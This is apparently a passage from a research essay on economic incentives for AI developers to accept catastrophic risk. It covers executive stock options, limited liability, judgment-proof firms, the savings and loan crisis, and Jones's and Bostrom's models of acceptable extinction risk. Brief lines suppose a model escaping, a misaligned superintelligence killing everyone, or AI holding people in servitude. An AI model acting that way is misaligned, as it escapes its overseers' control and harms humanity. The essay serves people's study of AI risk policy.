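*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2024) examines harm to workers rather than to shareholders. It compares chief executives' vega with official findings of violations at 1,916 American companies from 2000 to 2018. The violations included breaches of health and safety rules and other mistreatment of workers. A vega one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.7% more violations and 5.5% more in penalties. Heavier workloads and lower safety-related spending accounted for some of the link, which was weaker at companies whose directors were less busy and could supervise the executive more closely.

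Violations also fell after the 2005 accounting change reduced executives' vega. That supports a causal effect, although Shue and Townsend's doubts about the episode apply here too.

Product recalls show a similar pattern. Gilroy (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, reports that three University of Notre Dame researchers studied 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. The larger the share of an executive's pay that came from options over two years, the more likely the company was to recall a product in the next year. The researchers think such executives favour speed over thoroughness and so allow more mistakes. The link was strongest for executives new to the job, and chief executives who had founded their companies were "more or less immune".

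### Applying the results to AI companies

The studies of violations and recalls are the most relevant to a developer who might endanger the public, because the executives stood to gain from a higher share price while workers or customers bore much of the harm. These studies make it plausible that large financial rewards would lead some AI executives to rush a release or spend too little on safety. But the executives studied were not risking their own lives, and no study of stock options measures how executives weigh their own death against what they might gain.

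Share-price volatility, the most common measure in this research, is a poor guide to how dangerous an AI system is. An AI company could make its shares far more volatile by doubling its debt, without changing its models. It could also skip an important safety test, and its share price might not move until something went wrong. Shue and Townsend's finding on borrowing is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI executive would deploy a risky system. Carline and colleagues' finding is more useful because it concerns what companies chose to do, but opening a riskier line of business is still very different from risking a catastrophe.

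The size of the rewards also makes these findings hard to apply to AI founders. Shue and Townsend studied increases of around 10% to 15% in an executive's grant, while a founder's fortune might grow a hundredfold. They warn that very large grants to executives with little other wealth could reduce risk-taking. Their estimates suggest that options have about twice as much effect at technology and finance companies as elsewhere, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

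The executives in these studies also worked for boards that could dismiss them, and most could expect to find another job if a bet failed. Drechsler's model implies that they took less risk because they could be dismissed, and more because they could find other work. An AI founder who controls the board has less reason to fear dismissal, but would have no other job to go to if the bet caused human extinction. The company data can't show which of these differences affects risk-taking more.

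The recall study also casts doubt on whether results for hired managers apply to founders. It suggests that founders care more about protecting the company than about a large payout, which would explain why options had so little effect on them. An AI founder with the same priorities might ignore the incentives in their pay and still release a dangerous model if they thought the company would otherwise fall behind.

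## Limited liability and losses that fall on others

Suppose an owner has put $10 million into a company and can choose between two projects. The safe one earns $5 million. The risky one is equally likely to earn $40 million or lose $100 million, so on average it loses $30 million. But because of limited liability, the owner can lose only the $10 million they invested. The risky project therefore earns them $15 million on average, so they choose it over the safe one. If it fails, the other $90 million of losses falls on other people, who lose $45 million on average from the owner's choice.

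This is *risk-shifting*, or choosing a riskier course because other people will bear part of the loss. The owner would prefer the safe project if they had more than $30 million at stake.

If the other $90 million belongs to lenders, they can protect themselves by charging more or refusing to lend, as Jensen and Meckling pointed out. But someone made ill by a leak from the company's factory never agreed to bear the risk and had no chance to charge for it.

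### People who cannot pay for the harm they cause

A person or company is *judgment-proof* if they can't pay for the harm they cause, so the threat of damages deters them too little. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out how such people behave. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of harm as if it did only $30,000, because a court can't take more than they have. Large companies can be judgment-proof too. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

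Shavell found that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause take up too many dangerous activities and take too little care in them. Let *x* be the cost of the care a person takes, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *L* the harm it would do and *y* the person's assets. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. If *y* is smaller than *L*, a risk-neutral person who must pay for any accident they cause will instead minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. Each precaution then reduces their own expected loss by less than it reduces the expected harm, so they take less care than is socially best. If *y* is small enough, they take no care.

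For example, suppose a precaution takes $2,800 worth of effort and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 2%. It prevents $8,000 of expected harm but saves the person with $30,000 only $2,400, so they skip it. They also have little reason to buy insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium would cover harm they couldn't have paid for anyway.

This example assumes *strict liability*, under which people pay for any accident they cause. Under a *negligence* rule, they pay only if they failed to take proper care. If the precaution counts as proper care, taking it removes the person's entire expected liability of $3,000, so they take it. A negligence rule can make some people careful even though they couldn't pay for an accident in full. But it won't stop them from doing something too dangerous to be worthwhile, because once they have taken proper care, they pay nothing for the accidents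 that still happen.

Having few assets can sometimes make people more careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the economist T. Randolph Beard's argument that precautions are effectively cheaper for someone who might go bankrupt, because if an accident did bankrupt them, the money they spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to the victims. This effect is small when accidents are very unlikely, so it offers little reassurance about rare catastrophes.

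Risk aversion doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the owner from the first example has the square-root utility curve and another $90 million in savings, for a total of $100 million. If they had to pay the company's losses in full, a failure would take everything, and the risky project would be worth as much to them as a certain $35 million. The safe project would leave them with $105 million, so they would choose it. With limited liability, a failure leaves them with their $90 million in savings. The risky project is then worth about $114 million to them, so they choose it instead.

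*Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion* (Gollier, Koehl and Rochet, 1997) shows that a risk-averse firm with limited liability always takes on more risk than it would if it had to pay its losses in full. If the firm's value falls low enough, it will "bet for resurrection", putting as much as it can into the risky project.

Suppose an owner has the same utility curve but no wealth outside the company, and a project is equally likely to earn $50 million or lose $60 million. If the company is worth $50 million, keeping it and taking the gamble is worth only $25 million to the owner, who refuses. If the company is worth $10 million, keeping it and taking the gamble is worth $15 million, so the owner accepts. The owner is equally risk-averse in both cases but can lose $50 million in the first and only $10 million in the second.

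### The savings and loan crisis

The best-known case of failing companies gambling with other people's money is the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loan associations, or *thrifts*, used deposits to make long-term mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), counts 415 insolvent thrifts at the end of 1982.

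Closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the government fund that insured their deposits had only $6.3 billion. Regulators let them stay open and grow, while Congress and several states allowed thrifts to make riskier investments. Many thrifts attracted deposits by paying high interest and lent heavily to property developers. Depositors had little reason to worry, because the government guaranteed accounts of up to $100,000.

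New owners could also gamble with very little of their own money. A newly opened thrift could use $2 million from its owners to build $1.3 billion of assets by the end of its first year. If those assets then lost 0.2% of their value, the owners would lose their whole stake and other people would bear any further loss.

The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion. Deliberate gambling was one cause of the increase from $25 billion, along with fraud, inexperienced owners, weak supervision and a property slump in the Southwest. Rising interest rates caused the first wave of insolvencies.

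Comparing thrifts with different kinds of owner gives better evidence about incentives. Stock thrifts had shareholders who could profit from a successful gamble, while depositors or their insurer bore much of the cost of a failed one. Mutual thrifts had no separate shareholders. *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) found that stock thrifts had more variable profits than mutual thrifts between 1982 and 1988, and that mutual thrifts that converted to stock ownership invested more in risky assets. *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997) compared two thrifts that had been similar before 1983. One adopted a riskier strategy after converting to stock ownership and eventually failed, but it paid its controlling shareholders large sums.

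Some thrifts may have converted because their managers already wanted to take more risk, so these comparisons don't prove that ownership caused the difference. But the same pattern appeared in a later crisis. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* reports that mutual thrifts failed at a much lower rate than stock thrifts between 2007 and 2013, even after accounting for local economic shocks and other differences between them.

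### Why many failing companies don't gamble

Outside banking, the evidence is mixed. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, studied 184 oil and gas companies, which have to report spending on exploring for new fields separately from spending on developing known ones. Exploration is much riskier, with 26% of exploratory wells failing compared with 4% of development wells. Gilje found that companies explored less as their debts became harder to bear, the opposite of what we would expect if failing companies gamble. In years when debt was in the top quarter of the sample, exploration's share of investment was about a fifth lower.

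Heavily indebted companies may differ from others in ways besides their debt, so Gilje also examined the collapses in oil and gas prices in 1998 and 2008, which suddenly increased the burden of existing debt. Again, the companies hit hardest reduced their risk. Those with bank loans, debts due soon or strict loan conditions reduced it most, which suggests that lenders were restraining them. Gilje adds that companies may also reduce risk to protect their reputation with future lenders.

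*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2018) examines American companies hit by hurricanes. Companies already in moderate financial trouble took more risk afterwards, mostly by closing their safer lines of business, and became more likely to fail. Companies in severe trouble didn't take more risk. Aretz and colleagues think this is because they had more often broken the conditions of their loans, which gives lenders more control. Even moderately troubled companies reduced their risk if they had broken their loan conditions. *Empirical evidence of risk shifting in financially distressed firms* (Eisdorfer, 2008) also found signs that distressed companies gamble, since they increased their investment when markets became more volatile, while healthy companies cut theirs.

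Lenders can restrain a company because they know they are exposed and can set conditions in advance. The thrifts' depositors could also have set conditions, but their insurance gave them little reason to. People who live near a polluting factory usually have no such power over it. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Toxic emissions from those subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution control rather than because they produced more. Shavell's theory predicts this lack of care, although the effect was modest.

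With AI, the public is more like the factory's neighbours than like a bank. Gilje's results are therefore weak evidence that AI companies would avoid endangering the public, even if their lenders and investors keep them from taking reckless financial risks.

### Four limits on what a person can lose

Four different limits can leave a decision-maker with less to lose than everyone else combined.

| Limit | The most the person can lose | What they still have |
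|---|---|---|
| An option contract | The value of the option | Their life and other wealth |
| Limited liability | Their investment in the company | Their life and other wealth |
| Exhausted personal wealth | Everything they own | Their life and ability to earn |
| Death | Everything | Nothing |

In the earlier example, the owner has $10 million in a company and $90 million in savings, which limited liability protects. Without that protection, the owner would have exactly enough to pay for a $100 million loss, and so would have good reason to avoid one. If the loss were $1 billion, the owner would be judgment-proof, and others would bear the remaining $900 million. In either case, making the owner pay more would give them more reason to be careful.

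If failure would kill the owner, limited liability protects only what their heirs receive. Death resembles limited liability in that the harm to others can be far greater than anything the decision-maker can lose. But death may be an extremely large loss to the decision-maker, whereas limited liability keeps their loss small. Suppose a risk-neutral owner considers their own death as bad as losing $1 billion. If a failure would certainly kill them, the risky project has an expected value to them of minus $480 million, so they refuse it.

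Premise 1 treats death and ruin alike, but only ruin can explain why a selfish person accepts a gamble they would refuse if they had to pay for all the losses.

### Whether AI developers could pay

An AI disaster could bankrupt a company without killing anyone who worked there, so the ordinary problem of companies being unable to pay the damages they owe might still matter. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, examined which developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, while many start-ups plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge because they might have needed to raise the money from investors the disaster had just frightened.

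Trout previously argued that the main problem with AI companies' incentives was their being judgment-proof, but now thinks other pressures, including the race for market share, matter at least as much. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents. This is only a guess about two people, but it would be surprising if $20 billion were decisive for companies that now raise and spend such large sums.

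Damages of $20 billion are also small next to the value of the largest developers. In Trout's figures from 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were worth in the low trillions, compared with $300 billion for OpenAI and about $60 billion for Anthropic. Damages of $20 billion would be 1% of the value of a $2 trillion company. A founder who owned 2% of that company would lose about $400 million in share value, but would also receive 2% of any profit from taking the risk. As long as the company can pay, the founder's share of the losses matches their share of the gains, so limited liability does little to encourage recklessness.

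But Trout based the $20 billion figure on what insurers can cover, and an AI catastrophe could do far more harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so 2,000 deaths would amount to $20 billion of harm. The harm from 200,000 deaths would equal the value of a $2 trillion company, and a million deaths would amount to $10 trillion.

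Courts might award less than $10 million for each death, but a company responsible for so many deaths would probably lose much of its market value before it could pay anyone. Even the largest developers could therefore be judgment-proof for a disaster that most of humanity would survive.

### Extinction as the limiting case

As a disaster grows, the developer's assets cover a smaller share of the harm. A company worth $2 trillion could pay for all of a $20 billion disaster but at most 20% of a $10 trillion one. After extinction it would pay nothing, however large its assets, because no one would be left to sue it or hear the case.

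Damages give a company more reason to prevent a moderate disaster than to prevent extinction, because extinction would leave no one to collect them. At $10 million per life, a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people means expected damages of $1 billion if the company can pay, while a 1% chance of killing everyone means none.

Liability could still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly. Trout expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to help against extinction too, insofar as the two risks are related. For example, security improvements made to avoid a lawsuit over a stolen model might also stop a more dangerous model from escaping. But the threat of damages gives a company no reason to pay for a precaution that would help only against extinction. Commercial insurance can't provide that reason either, so any financial penalty for risking extinction would have to come before the disaster,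 as some proposed liability reforms would allow. Without such a penalty, the main restraint on a purely selfish developer is the prospect of their own death, and its strength depends on how much they value survival.

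## How much risk of death a self-interested person would accept

How much risk a selfish developer would accept depends on how much better success would make their life. Let *U*₀ be the utility of their life as it is, *U*₁ its utility after success, and zero the utility of death. If the chance of dying is *p*, going ahead has an expected utility of (1 − *p*)*U*₁, because death adds nothing. The developer prefers this to *U*₀ whenever *p* is below

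*p*\* = 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁

A self-interested person's *private threshold* is the highest risk of death they would accept. In the toy example, it is about 9.1% for the developer (1 − 1/1.1) and 1% for the bystander (1 − 1/1.01), so only the developer accepted the 5% risk.

Setting the value of death at zero is only a choice of scale, like setting zero degrees at the freezing point of water. The highest risk of death the person would accept depends on how much better than death their life is now, compared with how much better than death it would be after success.

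### What money alone can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. Jones starts from the usual American value of about $10 million for a life, which comes to $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

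Jones combines this figure with a standard family of utility curves. If *c* is a person's yearly consumption as a multiple of today's American average, the utility of a year is

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − *γ*)

or *ū* + log *c* if *γ* is 1. As in the formula for fund managers, *γ* measures risk aversion. The higher it is, the sooner extra consumption stops making much difference. Jones sets the constant *ū* so that an average American's year of life is worth six years' consumption, which gives that person a utility of 6 on every curve.

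With log utility, *ū* is 6, and utility keeps rising as consumption grows, but more and more slowly. When *γ* is 2, *ū* is 7 and the formula simplifies to 7 − 1/*c*. This is *bounded utility*, because no amount of consumption can raise it above 7.

The following example uses these curves but isn't one of Jones's. Someone gets one chance to multiply their consumption by 1,000 for the rest of their life, at some risk of dying immediately.

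| Consumption now | Consumption after success | Threshold with log utility | Threshold with *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 a year | $40 million a year | 54% | 14% |
| $40 million a year | $40 billion a year | 35% | 0.014% |

With log utility, success raises the average consumer's utility from 6 to about 12.9, so they should accept a risk of death of up to about 54% (1 − 6/12.9). With *γ* at 2, success raises their utility only from 6 to 6.999. Under the same assumption, someone who already consumes $40 million a year starts at 6.999, and no amount of money can add more than 0.001, so they should refuse any risk above about 1 in 7,000.

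For a 5% risk of death to be worthwhile for that person, success would have to raise their utility by about 0.37, roughly 370 times the most that money could add. If utility is bounded in this way and the developer is already very rich, premise 2 has to rest on gains in power, status or length of life.

With log utility, money could be enough, since the same person would accept a 35% risk of death for a thousandfold gain. Both utility curves fit the value of life at average consumption, but there is little evidence about how people would value $40 billion a year. Jones points out that with *γ* at 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. He finds this unappealing, and a large body of economic research uses a *γ* above 1.

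### Faster growth and longer lives

In Jones's main model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and each person has a 1% chance of dying each year. AI might raise growth to 10% a year or make consumption infinite immediately. It might also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Using AI carries a one-time, immediate risk of killing everyone.

Jones calculates how much risk a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing should accept. Everyone in the model gains and loses alike, so the results also apply to a selfish person who discounts the future at 1% a year, counting each year's wellbeing as 1% less important than the previous year's.

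| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With *γ* at 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half the 14% in the one-off example. That example held the average person's consumption constant, but in Jones's model the average person would get much richer even without AI, so they have less to gain from the gamble.

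The estimates are also very sensitive to the size of the risk. In a simpler version of the model, people choose how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year. With log utility, they should run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With *γ* at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start at all, even with log utility. Jones notes that nobody knows the risk well enough to rule out either figure.

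Halving the death rate has such a large effect because an extra year of life adds a full year's utility, while extra consumption only improves years the person would have had anyway. At a constant level of wellbeing and with 1% discounting, a person's future is worth 50 years if the death rate is 1% (1 ÷ 0.02) and about 67 years if it is 0.5% (1 ÷ 0.015). The person would therefore accept up to a 25% risk of death to halve the death rate even if consumption never changed, which accounts for most of the 26.5% threshold in the table.

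Wealth doesn't reduce the risk of death a person would accept for a longer life. If success leaves each year as good as before but provides more of them, the utility of a year cancels out of *U*₀/*U*₁ and only the number of years matters. A person with 40 years left who values every year equally would accept a 5% risk of immediate death for slightly more than two extra years, whether they consume $40,000 a year or $40 million. A rich founder who would refuse a 1-in-1,000 risk for more money might therefore accept a far larger one for a cure for ageing.

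### Forty years against 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts only the benefit of longer life. He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. Superintelligence might give everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and at that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *p* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, *p* would have to be below 33%.

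Bostrom uses these numbers to argue that developing AI is more like having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease than like playing Russian roulette. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it they will die anyway. Similarly, everyone alive today will die within decades if nothing changes, whereas someone who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home safely. In the formula, the disease makes *U*₀ small, which makes a large risk worthwhile.

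The patient in the comparison has only months to live, though, while a healthy 35-year-old has decades. How much those decades are worth relative to a much longer life depends on how the person values the distant future. In Bostrom's formulas, a life with a constant yearly risk of death *m* and a discount rate *ρ* is worth 1/(*m* + *ρ*) years. With a discount rate of 3%, the average person's present life is worth about 18 years (1 ÷ 0.055) and the 1,400-year life about 33 (1 ÷ 0.0307). Discounting therefore lowers the highest acceptable risk of death from 97% to 44%.

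| How the person values future years | Threshold for 1,400 years instead of 40 |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% |
| 1.5% discount rate | 61% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 5% discount rate | 32% |
| 3% discount rate and risk aversion about length of life | 35% |

Discounting limits the value of a long life much as bounded utility limits the value of money. At a 3% discount rate, even living forever would be worth only 33 years, and the threshold would be 45%. The exact figure of 1,400 years therefore hardly matters to someone who discounts at that rate, although it matters a great deal to someone who doesn't discount.

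The last row also accounts for Bostrom's observation that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Studies in health economics suggest that an extra ten years means more to someone who would otherwise have 30 than to someone who would otherwise have 1,390. Bostrom represents this with a gently concave curve, on which the highest risk of death worth accepting to double one's remaining life is about 40%.

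Success might also make each year of life better. If life afterwards were twice as good, the threshold at a 3% discount rate would rise from 44% to 72%. People who are already comfortable have less room for such improvement. Bostrom concludes that the old, sick, poor and miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and content.

Older people would accept much more risk. At a 3% discount rate, someone who expects to live another 10 years would accept up to a 76% risk of death, compared with 34% for someone who expects another 60. This assumes that old people still want more life. Some people think that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Bostrom suspects that this view reflects the illness and loneliness that often come with old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more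 than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

So a rich, healthy, middle-aged founder has less reason to gamble than most of the people Bostrom describes. At 80, the same founder could have much more reason to gamble than in middle age, even with the same fortune and the same estimate of the danger.

### Waiting for a safer launch

The 97% threshold applies to a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Bostrom's heart patient might also be able to wait for a better surgeon. Suppose safety research reduces the risk by a tenth each year. If the risk is now 50%, waiting a year cuts it by five percentage points, while the average person has only about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, so it is better to wait. If the risk is 5%, the same wait cuts it by half a point, so it is better to launch.

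In Bostrom's model, someone who counts every year equally should launch once the risk falls below

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death now (2.5%), *m*₁ is the yearly risk after success (0.07%) and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the danger. If research makes no progress, *r* is zero and the formula gives 97% again. If the danger falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. So a person who would accept a 97% risk rather than never launch should, if they can wait, do so until the risk falls to 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, that takes nine years and five months. With a 3% discount rate, they should wait until the risk falls to 15%, which takes just over 11 years.

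Faster safety progress makes it worth waiting for a much safer launch. If the risk halves every year, a person who counts every year equally should wait until it falls to about 3.4%, which takes roughly four years from 50%. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at any risk below 69%, because they would probably die before waiting made much difference. The threshold also depends on how many years a person has left. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left should launch at 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it reaches 13%.

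Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system and can test it. In many versions of the model, the best course is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If people knew that ordinary medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most of them would still be alive to benefit.

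These results considerably weaken the case for gambling immediately, but only for a developer who controls the timing. A developer who expects a rival to launch first may not be able to wait for the danger to fall.

### Replies to Bostrom

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's wellbeing but mostly ignores their preferences. In *Full speed ahead!*, he imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He doubts that the answer would be 95%, 20% or even 1%, and expects most people to dismiss the question as crazy.

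This is a guess rather than a survey result, and people often answer strange questions badly. Bostrom also allows that people may misunderstand their own interests. But premise 5 concerns the utility that a developer actually tries to maximise, so it has to include a strong dislike of the gamble. If developers feel as Häggström expects the public to feel, they would accept far less risk than Bostrom's model implies. Some people may not want a very long life, and 1,400 years would then appeal to them no more than 40.

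Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, whereas a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström thinks a developer should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a strong objection to using the surgery comparison to justify a launch, but it doesn't lower the risk of death a selfish developer would accept, because such a person wouldn't mind acting without permission.

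In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, similarly argued that counting people's own life-years leaves out other things they want, such as happy lives for their children and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that the paper deliberately examines one narrow moral view, which might be part of a more plausible one. The paper also says that its models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

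Another commenter reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Starting from a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, a selfish person would wait about eight months, while the more generous person would wait 11 years, until the risk was about 6%. The generous person would still expect to live roughly another 1,000 years, so a modest concern for others can greatly reduce the risk a person accepts.

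Other commenters doubted that everybody would receive the longer life. If only billionaires could get the treatment, an AI founder would have a much better reason to gamble than an ordinary person. Suppose both have 40 years left and discount at 3%, but the founder is certain to get the treatment while the ordinary person has a one-in-ten chance. The founder would accept up to a 44% risk of death, and the ordinary person up to about 7%. Unequal access could therefore make developers willing to take more risk than the public, even if money could not.

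Several commenters also complained that Bostrom gives too little attention to other ways of living longer, such as better medicine or *cryonics*, freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer, but noted that few people sign up for cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow.

### Whether death is the worst outcome

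All these thresholds set the utility of failure at zero, as if failure meant the developer's own immediate death and nothing else mattered to them. If failure has some other utility, *D*, the threshold becomes

*p*\* = (*U*₁ − *U*₀)/(*U*₁ − *D*)

A slow catastrophe makes *D* positive. Suppose someone has 40 years left, success would give them 60, and a failed launch would kill them only after 20 years. They would accept up to a 50% chance of failure, compared with 33% if failure would kill them at once. Bostrom also thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, which is another reason a developer might accept a higher chance of failure.

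For a parent, *D* may be negative, because extinction would kill their children too. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that people who aren't purely selfish can partly hedge against *mortality risk* (the ordinary chance that one person dies) by having children, but can't hedge against extinction this way. The surgery comparison misses this difference, because a heart patient's family would survive a failed operation but not a failed launch.

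Having children doesn't always lower the threshold by much, because they might gain from success too. Suppose a parent has 20 years left, their child has 60, and success would give each of them 1,400. At a 3% discount rate, the parent's threshold is 62% if they consider only themselves. If they care about the child's life as much as their own, it falls to 48%, because the child has more years to lose. Bostrom adds that younger people may want an earlier launch for their own parents' sake, and thinks that concern for relatives might roughly balance out across the population.

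A wish to leave something behind restrains people more reliably, provided success would do little more to satisfy it. Suppose the developer in the toy example values humanity's survival as much as their own present life. Their utility is then 2 if they stop, 2.1 if they succeed and zero if everyone dies, so their threshold falls from 9.1% to 4.8%. If they value humanity's survival ten times as much as their own life, it falls to 0.9%. Someone who wants future generations to remember their work has a similar reason for caution, since extinction would also destroy their existing reputation.

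Some outcomes could be worse than death even for a selfish person. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried that an AI might keep large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. Another replied that there would be no economic reason for this once machines did everything better than people, although cruelty would remain possible. A third noted that if medicine could keep people alive for centuries, their suffering could last that long too.

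Suppose every failure led to 1,400 years that were as bad as the years after success would be good. For someone with 40 years left who counts every year equally, the highest acceptable risk of failure would fall from 97% to 49%. If only one failure in ten ended this way and the rest brought immediate death, the highest acceptable risk would be 88%. So a small chance of such a fate does little to discourage someone who expects an enormous gain from success, but it could matter far more to someone with less to gain.

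The commenter who raised the danger of servitude worried mainly that powerful people would make AI obey them and use it to dominate everyone else. A developer who expected to be one of those people would not count this as a failure. It would be a reason for caution only if they thought they might be among the dominated, or cared about those who were.

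## The gap between privately and socially acceptable extinction risk

In Jones's model of AI and growth, if everyone gains alike from success and dies alike from failure, a selfish developer will accept exactly the same extinction risk as a planner who adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive. The size of the population makes no difference, even though extinction would kill 8 billion people and the developer counts only one of them.

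Suppose *N* people each have a utility of *U*₀ now and would have *U*₁ after success. Without AI, their total utility is *NU*₀. With AI and a probability *p* of extinction, their expected total utility is (1 − *p*)*NU*₁. The planner goes ahead if the second total is larger. *N* cancels, so *p* must be below 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁, which is also the selfish person's threshold. Population size doesn't affect the threshold because it increases the number of people who die if the gamble fails and the number who benefit if it succeeds in the same proportion.

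The *social threshold* is the highest risk of catastrophe worth accepting when the effects on everyone are counted. On the log utility curve, a year at average American consumption has a utility of 6, and doubling consumption raises it to about 6.7. If success would double everyone's consumption, the social threshold is about 10%, whether there are 100 people or 8 billion.

For 8 billion people, a 10% extinction risk means 800 million expected deaths, and many readers will find it monstrous to accept that in order to double incomes. In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. Jones notes that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and that this intuition could justify lower thresholds for acceptable risk.

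The number of victims does matter when few people share the gains. Suppose success would multiply the developer's consumption by 1,000 and do nothing for anyone else. The planner then weighs one person's gain of 6.9 against 8 billion lives worth 6 each, and should refuse any risk above about 1 in 7 billion. A developer who now lives like an average American would still accept a 54% risk.

### When the developer gains more than everyone else

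In a less extreme case, the developer's consumption rises 1,000-fold and everyone else's doubles. The developer would accept an extinction risk of up to 54%, and everyone else would accept up to about 10%. The social threshold is also about 10%, because one person's extra gain barely changes the total utility of 8 billion people. If the actual risk is 30%, the developer goes ahead, and everyone else's expected utility falls from 6 to 4.7.

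The gap would shrink if people other than the developer also gained a great deal. A successful system could cure diseases and make most goods very cheap, and the developer might capture only a small part of the benefit. If everyone's consumption rose 1,000-fold, the social threshold would rise to 54% and the gap would disappear. Sharing the gains widely would make the gamble more attractive to the public, but it would not reduce the danger or make the developer more careful.

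Bounded utility also narrows the gap. With *γ* at 2, doubling an average person's consumption provides half the utility that money could add. The developer's threshold is then 14% and everyone else's is 7.7%, so the thousandfold prize makes much less difference than it does with log utility.

Wealth can reverse the gap. Jones points out that poor people have more reason than rich people to gamble their lives for higher living standards. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year should accept a risk of up to 17% to double that consumption, while someone who consumes $40 million should refuse any risk above about 1 in 14,000. A very rich developer who wanted only money would therefore be far more cautious than the public. Such a developer might still gamble for a longer life, which could be available to everyone, or for the exclusive position of most powerful person in the world.

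### Caring about humanity and still taking the risk

The gap can persist even among people who want humanity to survive, because most of the loss falls on others. Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts describes a person choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human one for $10,000. They believe that handing work to such systems is slowly disempowering humanity, and they care about that, but their own case contributes very little, and they aren't willing to pay thousands of dollars to avoid that small contribution.

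Suppose hiring the AI lawyer adds a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. The expected loss is eight lives, or $80 million at the American value of $10 million a life. The client's own share is one cent, and they save $9,900 by hiring the AI. They would refuse on altruistic grounds only if they valued humanity's survival at more than $9.9 trillion of their own money. Grace notes that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer strangers who would benefit more from it, and that many say they don't care about humanity's survival for its own sake.

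The best reply is that even a developer's tiny concern for strangers could matter, because there are so many of them. The developer who would gain 1,000-fold while everyone else's consumption doubled might care about each other person one-billionth as much as about themselves. Eight billion people would then count eight times as much as the developer, and the developer's threshold would fall from 54% to 19%. If they cared one ten-millionth as much, it would fall to about 10.5%, almost the same as the social threshold.

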